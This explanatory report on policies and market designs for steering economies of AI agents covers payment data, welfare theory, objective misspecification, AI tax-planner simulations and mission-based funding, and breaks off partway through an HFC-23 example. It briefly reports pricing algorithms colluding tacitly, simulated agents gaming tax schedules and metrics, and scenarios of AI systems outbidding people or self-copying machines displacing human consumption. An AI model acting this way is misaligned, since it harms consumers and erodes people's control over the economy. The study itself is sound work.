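# Policies and market designs for steering AI agent economies toward human ends

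## What is an agent economy, and why might it need steering?

An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which AI agents make a large share of the transactions. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as purchases or negotiations, toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Economists and computer scientists have proposed steering measures, which are taxes, rules, market mechanisms and infrastructure meant to change what an agent economy produces or for whom. Few have a track record with AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from older markets with similar rules.

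The definition follows *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind. Its examples mainly concern agents that act for a user or an organisation. *The Agent Economy* (2026) uses the phrase in a more radical sense, for a market in which agents hold their own digital wallets, own assets and make binding agreements independently of any human operator. The difference matters in practice because a tax or a lawsuit has to be directed at someone, and most steering measures assume that the agent has a principal who can pay.

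### One purchase, several agents

Suppose a traveller asks a personal agent for a week in a beach hotel with a gym and sets a spending limit. The agent searches using what it has stored about the traveller's tastes, perhaps buys a feed of room availability from another service, and then approaches the booking agent that sells the room. A second traveller's agent wants the same room on the same dates. In Tomašev and colleagues' scenario, the two personal agents can bargain. One pays the other to give up the room, using a currency made for agents, and the agent that yielded later spends the money on something its user cares about more.

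The bargaining is hypothetical, but the means of payment exist. OpenAI introduced a wallet in November 2026 that lets an agent pay through the large card networks within limits that the customer sets, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Machines can make small purchases from each other through x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes the steps. The agent requests some data, and the server returns an error code meaning "payment required", with a price and an address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer, typically in a stablecoin (digital money meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar). A blockchain records the transfer and the server releases the data. Nobody opens an account or approves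 the payment, so the software may make dozens of decisions after the traveller makes one.

### How much agents buy today

Measured use of AI agents in ordinary retail is small but growing fast. Wahba cites a November 2026 analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, puts orders by agents in the days around Black Friday at 197 times the level of the previous year's peak season. Forter counts only orders in which an agent handles every step from finding the product to paying for it. It gives no absolute total, so the multiple shows that these orders are increasing but little about how many there are.

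Payments between machines are numerous and tiny. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. Adding other blockchains brings the x402 total above 165 million payments and $50 million, according to FintecDaily, or about 30 cents each on average. On Base, 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. The x402 total was roughly a third of one percent of the $15.6 billion that shoppers spent online on Cyber Monday 2026, an Adobe figure reported in *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B* (Revell, 2026). These cumulative totals also don't show changes in volume during the year. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reported in September that x402 volume had fallen 93% during the year.

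Forecasts are far larger, partly because they count more kinds of sales. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) reports a prediction of $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for the week around Black Friday, a much broader category than purchases an agent completes. Agents do not yet make a large share of the economy's transactions.

### Why markets often serve people, and where agents strain the argument

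The first welfare theorem is economists' precise account of when self-interested trade works well, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses it as a benchmark. It states that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium of competitive markets is Pareto efficient, meaning no other use of the same resources could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

The proof is simplest when people only exchange goods they already own. If another allocation made someone better off and no one worse off, anyone who gained would get a bundle that costs more at market prices than the one they chose, because otherwise they would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least as much as their old one. So *p·y* > *p·x*, where *p* is the market prices, *x* is the sum of all the bundles people chose and *y* is the sum of the new ones. But both allocations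 share out the same goods, so *y* = *x*, and the inequality is impossible.

Each step needs a condition. People must get the bundle they prefer among those they can afford. Everyone must face the same prices, and nobody can be powerful enough to change them. Each person's welfare must depend only on their own bundle. Even then, the outcome may not be fair, since an allocation that leaves one person with almost everything can be efficient. A companion result, the second welfare theorem, offers a remedy in principle, which is to redistribute what people start with and then let them trade.

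Agents could bring real markets closer to this ideal, because they search cheaply and compare many sellers. They also put pressure on every condition.

Nobody can write down everything they want from a hotel or a laptop, so an agent has to guess the rest. In a test by Visa that Wahba describes, 22 agents each made 15 shopping trips for everyday items, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or did not ask the right question. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two harms: the buyer ends up with a worse bundle of goods at the going prices, and the prices themselves may stop reflecting what people want. The harm to prices disappears if markets are large and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. Those conditions are unlikely to hold when millions of shoppers use copies of a few models, all of which may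 lean toward the same marketplace. But Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall.

The condition that one person's welfare depends only on their own bundle fails wherever there is an externality, a harm or benefit that a transaction imposes on people who are not party to it. Pollution is the textbook case. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case specific to agents, in which one agent fills a shared database with redundant text and makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Such harms are worrying because agents can act with little time or money. Haggling takes people time, which has always limited how much of it they do, but an agent can send ten thousand offers, or probe a seller's system all night, for very little money. This is still a prediction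 about agents, but there is a precedent in trading algorithms, which probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010. Hadfield and Koh recount that the crash erased about $1 trillion of market value in 15 minutes.

The remaining condition is equal prices, which fails when agents bargain. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites early experiments in which more capable agents got better deals for their users. If people with more money can buy better agents, and those agents make them more money, small advantages compound. Sellers may gain as well. Hadfield and Koh review simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement, and they point to evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Whether better comparison shopping outweighs these effects is an unsettled empirical question.

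### An economy that needs few workers

A deeper worry is that prices may stop reflecting what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and that payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make what households want because households have money, and households have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI replaces most of that work, both links weaken. This can happen without any agent being malicious, as firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to firms that do not, and spending shifts toward whatever AI-run businesses need.

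Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and perhaps grow richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears prosperous. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes that also ends in absolute disempowerment. In the model, machines can produce either consumer goods or more machines. When buyers cannot reliably tell ordinary machines from a variant that copies itself faster, the variant takes over and human consumption falls to zero.

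Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that this outlook may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already maintains large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, especially the elderly, and these transfers need not end. They can persist because taxpayers in effect punish one another for defecting. But Trammell and Ho concede that a shock could upset such an arrangement, and that democracy and the welfare state developed when workers could strike. Today's pensions show that support for a non-working minority can last, but they rest on states that still need most adults to work, so they don't show that support would last if nearly everyone needed it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption.

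If Kulveit and colleagues are right, correcting prices is not enough. Prices respond to whoever has money to spend, so how budgets are distributed would matter more than any tax on a particular harm.

### Two frameworks from Google DeepMind

The broadest plans for steering come from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind. *Virtual Agent Economies*, from September 2025, classifies agent economies by origin (deliberate or accidental) and by permeability, the degree to which events inside spread to the human economy and back. It describes the default as an accidental and highly permeable economy, in which a crash among agents would quickly spread to the human economy. It proposes deliberately designed markets instead, with auctions in which every user's agent starts with an equal budget, "missions" that direct agents toward public goals, and supporting systems for identity and records. Automated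 overseers would monitor the markets at machine speed and pass the hardest cases to people.

In their December paper on safety, Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to perform any task people routinely do, may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis, and a coordinator assembles a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately would miss what the group can do. They propose four layers of defence: market design, including fees on harmful activity; minimum safety standards for each agent; live monitoring; and outside regulation through mechanisms such as liability and insurance.

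Both papers make proposals and report no trials. The December plan relies on its layers failing for largely unrelated reasons, which is doubtful if the traders and the automated overseers run on similar models with similar blind spots. The plan also contains a tension that the paper calls the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel through which it does so can also let harm out.

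### The case for waiting

Someone can agree that all of these risks are real and still oppose new rules now. Contract, fraud, consumer-protection and competition law already apply when software places an order. Developers and shops lose customers when agents buy the wrong things, so they already have reason to improve the agents. The market is small and its shape uncertain, as the collapse in x402 volume illustrates, and a rule written for today's protocols could entrench them. Licences and audits also have fixed costs, which a large platform can spread over millions of transactions and a start-up cannot, so early rules may protect the firms they aim to restrain. Tomašev and colleagues accept part of this argument in the December framework. They want disclosure duties to vary with a firm's size, and warn that powerful interests could capture a central oversight body for their own ends.

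Existing law leaves gaps in liability, however. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that a principal normally answers only for what an agent had actual or apparent authority to do. An instruction as open as "go make $1 million" leaves that authority undefined. Competition also has limits, because customers who never see the offers an agent passed over can hardly tell a good agent from a mediocre one. Delay is risky because, as Tomašev and colleagues observe in the September paper, permeability results from many separate choices, so no single actor can reverse it later.

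At present volumes, there is a strong case for holding off on economy-wide taxes. The case for putting off deciding who is responsible for an agent's contracts is much weaker, because that question arises with the first bad purchase. Small trials are compatible with either waiting or acting now, and the September paper recommends several, such as letting agents manage a campus energy grid or allocate water in one farming district.

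### Four kinds of measure

Some steering measures use taxes or fees to put a price on trades, messages, computation or claims on a person's attention. Others control who may take part in a market, through registration, licences and identifiers that link an agent to somebody responsible. A third group allocates resources or votes through equal-budget auctions, quadratic voting (in which each extra vote on a question costs more than the last) and collective missions. The rest make rules enforceable through money with built-in spending limits, conditions that payment networks impose, or records that let a supervisor reconstruct a deal.

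Few of these measures work alone. Suppose a scheme grants every person 100 credits to spend through an agent. Someone who registers a thousand invented people collects 100,000. This is a Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to gain extra influence or resources. Agents make it easy because one operator can run thousands of plausible accounts at once. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one unique person, before handing out certain allocations. Similarly, if a tax exempts small traders, a large one can avoid it by splitting itself into many small ones.

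## Can a whole market be given a welfare objective?

Every steering measure rests on some view of which outcomes are better. The most direct approach is to write that view as a formula that scores outcomes, then let a human or AI planner adjust the market's rules to raise the score. Such a formula, which economists call a social welfare function, ranks outcomes for a group by how well each member fares. The evidence on this approach comes from theory and from simulated economies with at most a hundred workers, and none comes from working markets of AI agents.

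### Three rules, three answers

Let *u₁*, *u₂*, …, *uₙ* stand for the welfare of *n* people. Three common rules are:

- the sum, or utilitarian rule: *W* = *u₁* + *u₂* + … + *uₙ*
- the product, or Nash rule, for positive values: *W* = *u₁* × *u₂* × … × *uₙ*
- the worst-off, or maximin rule: *W* = min(*u₁*, *u₂*, …, *uₙ*)

Suppose a market could divide some computing time among three people in three ways. Each rule prefers a different one (in bold).

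| Allocation | Welfare of each person | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 | **10** |
| Y | 2, 20, 20 | **42** | 800 | 2 |
| Z | 8, 12, 16 | 36 | **1,536** | 8 |

The sum ranks Y first, although one person gets almost nothing. Maximin ranks X first, and would do so even if Y gave the other two people 2,000 each. The product responds to proportional changes, so doubling one person's welfare exactly offsets halving another's, and very low values reduce the product sharply.

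Fairness can reduce the total. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "price of fairness", the gap between the highest total available and the total under a fair distribution. In this example, the gap is 6 for Z and 12 for X, out of 42. Tomašev and colleagues add that preferences about fairness vary between cultures, which makes it harder to pick one rule for a market that crosses borders.

### Arrow's theorem and the problem of comparing people

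If a planner asks each person's agent to rank the options and then takes majority votes, the result may not be a consistent ranking, so the planner may still have to choose a rule. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in it does, that the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two, and that no one person's preferences always decide the result.

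The sum, the product and maximin avoid Arrow's result because they use amounts of welfare as well as rankings. But they require some way to put different people's welfare on comparable scales, and nobody has an instrument for that. Suppose we record the first person's welfare in units a tenth of the size, so that their scores become 100, 20 and 80 although nobody's life has changed. The sum now favours X and maximin favours Y. The product still favours Z, because changing one person's units multiplies every product by the same number. However, the product depends on where zero is set. If we instead add ten points to everyone's original scores, again without changing anyone's life, the product favours Y.

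Money can serve as a common scale in a market, but a rich person will outbid a poor one for something that both need equally. Asking agents how much their principals care gives each agent a reason to exaggerate. Arrow's theorem still allows a welfare objective, but it means that somebody has to choose the rule and the scale, and people who lose by that choice will have reasonable grounds to dispute it.

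### How a measure stops tracking its goal

Even after choosing a rule, a planner cannot observe welfare directly and has to rely on something it can count, such as ratings or completed purchases. Such measures tend to stop tracking welfare once they are optimised, a problem known as Goodhart's law. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it in 2018.

The regressional form comes from luck. Suppose a marketplace sends orders to the sellers with the highest ratings, and each rating is the seller's true quality plus an independent random error. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a seller rated two points above the mean is, on average, only one point above it in true quality. The top-rated seller out of ten thousand will therefore usually fall further short of its rating than the top-rated seller out of ten.

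In the extremal form, a pattern breaks down far outside the range where people observed it. Human shoppers who complete more purchases may well be more satisfied, but we can infer little from that about an agent that completes ten thousand in a night.

The causal form arises when a planner targets something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, healthy markets tend to have a small gap between buying and selling prices, but capping the gap does not make a market healthy and may drive dealers out.

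In the adversarial form, someone with other aims games the measure. If a planner rewards trading volume, one operator can have two agents sell the same item back and forth. The remedies also differ. A second, independent rating reduces the role of luck but does little against an operator who can fake both ratings. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues expect sufficiently capable groups of agents to find such weaknesses, and recommend treating incentive design as a continuing contest.

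### What happens when the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how bad the result can get when a person cares about *L* features of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The machine keeps raising its score on the objective it was given. If it settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because if one were any higher, the machine could still reduce it to gain more of a feature in the objective.

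Their main theorem is stronger. It says that the person's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever features the objective includes. This requires two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*. This typically holds when extra amounts of each feature bring less and less benefit relative to their cost.
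- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. An objective that counts only revenue and engagement is highest at about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, total utility rises at first and then falls, whichever pair of features the objective rewards. The loss is limited here because pushing an omitted feature below zero would not increase the rewarded ones. The loss can be far larger when an omitted feature can get much worse, as pollution can.

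Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also derive remedies. If the machine must leave every omitted feature as it found it, any increase in its score is a real gain, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective regularly, each time rewarding the features that currently offer the most utility for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the machine does not waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe instruction is to switch the machine off at once. Combining regular revision with protection of the omitted features leads to the best feasible state, under further assumptions about the shape of utility and of the resource limit.

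The speed condition is hard to meet in agent markets, because agents may complete thousands of trades between two reviews. The model also assumes one person with one utility function, so its guarantees do not cover disagreement between people.

### The AI Economist

In the best-known attempt to optimise a welfare function for a simulated market, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained an AI planner to set income tax rates for AI workers who were learning at the same time. A longer preprint of the same title (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) gives the full specification.

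Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, and trade them for coins in an auction. A worker can use one unit of each material to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes effort. Skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell, although nobody programmed those roles. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate from 0 to 100% for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers.

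Each worker tries to maximise

*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*

where *C* is the worker's coins, *L* is total effort, and η = 0.23 makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the one before. Workers and planner both use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. Because every change in tax changes what the workers should do, training them together is unstable. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then exposed them to highly random tax rates before letting the planner optimise.

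They tried two objectives for the planner. One is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income. They call it utilitarian, although it gives poorer workers more weight than the plain sum does. The other is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − (*N*/(*N* − 1)) × Gini

where *N* is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. If the three allocations in the table above were coins, this objective would score X at 30, Y at 24 and Z at 28. It would agree with maximin on the winner, but only narrowly.

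The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

τ(*z*) = (1 − *G*(*z*)) / (1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) *e*(*z*))

Here τ(*z*) is the tax rate on the next coin earned at income *z*, and *G*(*z*) is the average weight that the welfare function gives to people earning more than *z*. *a*(*z*) is larger when fewer people earn more than *z* relative to the number earning about *z*. The elasticity *e*(*z*) measures how strongly people's income responds to tax. Under the formula, tax rates are high where the welfare function gives little weight to people earning more than *z*, and low where people would respond by earning much less.

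In a simple one-step economy that met the Saez formula's assumptions, the AI planner set nearly the same tax rates as the formula. In the trading economy with four workers, it beat the Saez tax by 8% on the weighted sum and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, Zheng and colleagues report smaller gains of 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was fair to Saez because they searched for the elasticity at which the formula performed best, which was about 3. A standard regression on the simulated data gave 0.87.

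The planner's advantage came largely from interactions that the formula leaves out. When the tax rate on the highest-earning builder rose, that builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell and the poorer gatherers lost income, even though the higher rate did not apply to them.

The workers also learned to game the schedule. The planner's rates were highest on middle incomes, which rewards uneven earnings. If the rate is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% from there to 160, and 10% above that, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in tax. A worker who earns the same total as 20 coins one year and 300 the next pays 80. High earners in the simulation saved tax in this way by shifting work between years. They did not do this under a version of the US federal schedule, where marginal rates only rise with income and uneven earnings save no tax. The AI planner still achieved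 higher welfare than the alternatives because it had learned its rates against workers who behaved this way.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish this gaming from evasion, since their workers could not hide income as real taxpayers can. They also say that conclusions from this simulated economy are not meant for the real world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the planner's lead depends on the welfare function chosen and on nobody responding in ways that the simulation leaves out. The choice of function mattered in the experiments, where the Saez tax always beat the US schedule on the weighted sum but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

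Some theoretical work suggests that payments can steer agents that are still learning. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a principal who estimates the smallest payments that bring about the desired actions, then uses them to make an agent take account of harm to others. Under regularity conditions, the average welfare loss per round shrinks toward zero, but the principal must already have a measure of welfare.

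### Planners built from language models

More recent projects replace the specially trained networks with language models, which are given a description of the economy and output a decision. In *LLM Economist* (2025), by Karten, Li and colleagues, copies of a small language model act as up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds modelled on US census data, and decide how many hours to work. Another copy proposes tax rates and is then shown how welfare changes.

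With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates produced a welfare score 93% above that of the actual US rates. A Saez-style schedule, tuned by trying many variations on the rates, scored 114% above the US rates. This result does not match the abstract's claim of an improvement over Saez solutions. The planner's gain over US rates is also hard to interpret, because much of it may come from removing penalties that the designers built in. In this version, a worker suffers a large fixed penalty if the language model judges that the worker is dissatisfied with the tax schedule.

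Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner, but elections did not settle whose welfare the planner would serve. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped under good planners and drifted under poor ones.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, with language models playing both the households and the government. It scored each tax system by multiplying equality by productivity. The language-model government did no better than the US or Saez systems for the first 40 months, but scored higher later. An economy without taxes scored lowest throughout, partly because its productivity was very low. In the AI Economist, by contrast, the untaxed economy always had the highest productivity.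 Both projects measure productivity by how much money people hold, so the contradiction probably comes from how each simulator models work and spending. That is a good reason not to trust either ranking outside its own simulator.

Other researchers test the models' judgement more directly. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tests how language models distribute welfare as rulers of a simulated community. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) put a language model in charge of policy in six macroeconomic simulators. They score its actions by what then happens to the simulated economy, because a policy that sounds reasonable can still be inconsistent with how economies behave. Some effects appear only several quarters later, which makes it hard for the model to learn which action caused them.

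### Ways to limit the damage

Adding indicators to an incomplete objective reduces what it omits but does not make it complete. The score in TaxAgent left out inflation, which settled at about 8% under the language-model government and was lower under the Saez schedule. Combining several indicators into one index brings back the original problem, because the ranking of outcomes depends on the weights. Keeping them separate makes trade-offs visible, but someone still has to choose between them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies a version of the choice between one index and separate indicators for AI, comparing a single score with several social metrics as feedback to a language model that writes policies for groups of agents.

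Floors instead rule out some outcomes before any optimising begins. If a planner maximises the sum but nobody may fall below 5, Z replaces Y as the best allocation in the table. If the floor is 9, only X remains. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a floor limits how far an omitted feature can fall, and so how much harm the objective can do. But the machine may push the feature down to the floor, so the floor has to be a level that people would accept. Floors can also act as emergency brakes. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that respond to signs of instability, such as a sudden jump in trades between agents, first with higher fees or rate limits and then, if necessary, with a general pause.

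Periodic human revision can catch harms that nobody listed in advance, but it is hard to time. In LLM Economist, tax years of 8 steps brought welfare to only 62% of the best achievable level, because workers had no time to adjust before the rates changed again. Tax years of 128 steps brought it to 90%. A planner therefore has to wait long enough to see what a rule does, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires revision before the world has changed much. In a fast market, there may be no interval that satisfies both requirements. One way to gain time is to weaken the optimisation, an approach that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces through several earlier papers.

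A planner can also leave the objective to individuals, so that each agent serves its own principal and prices reconcile their demands. Tomašev and colleagues favour decentralised methods partly because combining so many people's preferences can easily exceed any single coordinator's capacity. Decentralising also prevents one badly chosen formula from misdirecting the whole market. But under standard assumptions, a competitive market still implicitly maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, and people with more to spend generally get larger weights. Equal starting budgets would reduce that bias.

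Individual choice works badly where people share a resource. If everyone fishes as much as they like, the stock collapses, even though everyone would be better off with limits. *Deep mechanism design*, an article on economic rules learned by AI, points out that such situations often have several stable outcomes, some much better for everyone than others, and that a planner might help people reach a good one. Setting a central objective is much easier for a fishery than for a whole economy, because the planner can count the fish and most users agree that the stock should survive.

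## Can agents be organised around a collective mission?

A mission economy gives a market one concrete public goal, such as restoring a fishery, and pays whoever helps to reach it. The economist Mariana Mazzucato developed the idea for human institutions. The most familiar example is the Apollo programme, in which the US government set a goal and a deadline and paid many organisations to solve the problems that stood in the way. In *Mission-oriented innovation policies*, Mazzucato argues that such programmes require governments to create and shape markets as well as fix market failures.

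*Governing missions* lists five criteria for choosing a mission. The mission should matter to society, have a measurable target and a deadline, be ambitious but realistic, involve several disciplines and sectors, and allow competing bottom-up solutions. For example, "Cut the campus's evening electricity use by 10% by June" has a measurable target and a deadline, while "Use energy better" has neither.

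In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They tentatively suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because code can fix the rules, a digital currency can attach value to the goal, and human motives are more complicated. They expect coordination to be harder where agents have to work with people. In a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) describes a related future in which agents negotiate for people and check that others keep their agreements. The thesis sets a direction for research and is not evidence that such agents make anyone better off.

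### A campus energy grid, from goal to payment

Tomašev and colleagues name a campus energy grid as a possible pilot but do not specify its rules. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers.

The university first sets a goal of drawing 10% less electricity from the public grid between 5 and 8 p.m. over the winter. It also sets two limits. No room may fall below 19°C, and nobody may switch off a laboratory freezer. It then breaks the goal into tasks. Agents that run buildings, batteries and car chargers each offer to take on part of the cut. The library's agent offers to use 200 kilowatt-hours less one evening by heating the building earlier in the day.

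The university funds the work by issuing a mission currency, paying one credit for each kilowatt-hour cut. Agents can exchange credits for computing time. Tomašev and colleagues see two advantages in a separate currency for each goal. It divides a problem with many objectives into smaller ones, and it may stop a crash in one market from spreading to others. The university could also offer a prize, which pays once for a specified result, such as the first forecast of evening demand accurate to within 2%. Or it could make a purchase commitment, promising to buy every kilowatt-hour cut over the next two years at a fixed price, which would give suppliers a reason to invest in better equipment now.

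The university then has to verify the reduction. The meter shows that the library used 800 kilowatt-hours, but the university has to estimate what the library would have used otherwise, perhaps from similar evenings. If this baseline is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the library's agent earns 200 credits.

The last step is to share the credits. The library's agent relied on a forecast from a second agent, which may have bought weather data from a third. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass back along such chains according to how useful each contribution was, so that agents have a reason to specialise and improve, but they give no formula. One candidate is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each contributor adds on joining over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

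Suppose the library's agent could have cut 120 kilowatt-hours alone, the forecast raises the cut to 200, and the forecast alone cuts nothing. The forecaster adds 80 if it joins second and 0 if it joins first, so it gets the average, 40 credits, and the library's agent gets 160. But the figure of 120 is another estimate of something that never happened. The formula also rewards a forecaster for splitting its work between two agents. If each agent supplies half of the forecast, and each half is useless without the other, the three contributors share the extra 80 equally, and the forecaster's two agents get about 53 credits for the same work.

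Ordinary prices avoid this calculation, since the library's agent can buy the forecast at whatever price the two agents agree on. But the forecaster gets paid even if the forecast is wrong, and how the two split the gains depends on their bargaining power as well as on how useful the forecast is.

### What purchase commitments achieved for vaccines

The best-documented human scheme of this kind is the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against a major cause of pneumonia. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to it in 2007. The commitment addressed firms' tendency to build too little factory capacity. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that they expect buyers to bargain the price down toward the cost of production once a firm has built a factory, because it can no longer get its investment back.

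If the fund had only added a fixed subsidy to each dose, a firm without competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the entire fund, only more slowly. The designers therefore tied each firm's share of the fund to the capacity it promised. Firms signed ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each. The projected need was 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised *X* million a year received *X*/200 of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million a year in 2010, which entitled each to $225 million in subsidies on top of the price.

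By 2016 the programme was distributing more than 160 million doses a year in 60 of the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues, who helped to design the scheme, estimate that the vaccine immunised more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. It is harder to know how much of this effect the commitment caused, because nobody can observe what donors and firms would have done without it. The closest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the international alliance that ran the scheme, bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The two vaccines may differ in other ways that matter, so the comparison is only suggestive.

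Gavi's final evaluation credits the pilot with increasing supply and speeding up adoption, but found no evidence that it accelerated research on new vaccines. Price competition was weak, and there were serious shortages in the first three or four years. Médecins Sans Frontières' Access Campaign (2020) argues that pneumococcal disease was the wrong choice for the pilot. A vaccine had been on the market since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a commitment can expand production of something people already know how to make, but not that it can bring about an invention.

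Larger purchase programmes show that the approach can operate at scale. Gavi's *Investment Opportunity 2026–2030* (2024) reports that Gavi helped to provide 2 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine to 146 countries, though the number of doses is weak evidence of what would have happened without its help. Gavi's newer scheme for African manufacturers, worth up to $1 billion over ten years, combines a prize with a purchase commitment. Under the terms Gavi published in 2025, a manufacturer receives one payment when the World Health Organization approves its vaccine for purchase and another for each dose it delivers. EMPHNET's *Gavi to propose new incentives aimed at advancing vaccine manufacturing in Africa* put the first payment in the second half of 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

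### What community currencies achieved

There is less evidence on dedicated currencies. A community currency is money that a town, charity or interest group issues for use among its members. In a time bank, for example, an hour spent helping a neighbour buys an hour of somebody else's help. Early studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite found that such currencies increased participation in community life and created new links between members, but also met obstacles to adoption. More social contact is a benefit, but we can't tell from it how much better off members were overall.

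Members often want more help than others offer. A mission currency for agents would have a similar problem if its credits bought nothing that principals wanted. Making credits freely exchangeable for dollars would solve this, but it would also weaken the barrier between the agent market and the rest of the economy. One compromise in the literature is to allow exchange only up to a low limit.

### The HFC-23 case

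Some suppliers can enlarge the problem they are paid to solve, whereas a vaccine maker cannot easily create more children who need vaccinating. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon market set up by the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23. They sold the credits to polluters in rich countries, who used them to meet their own emissions limits.

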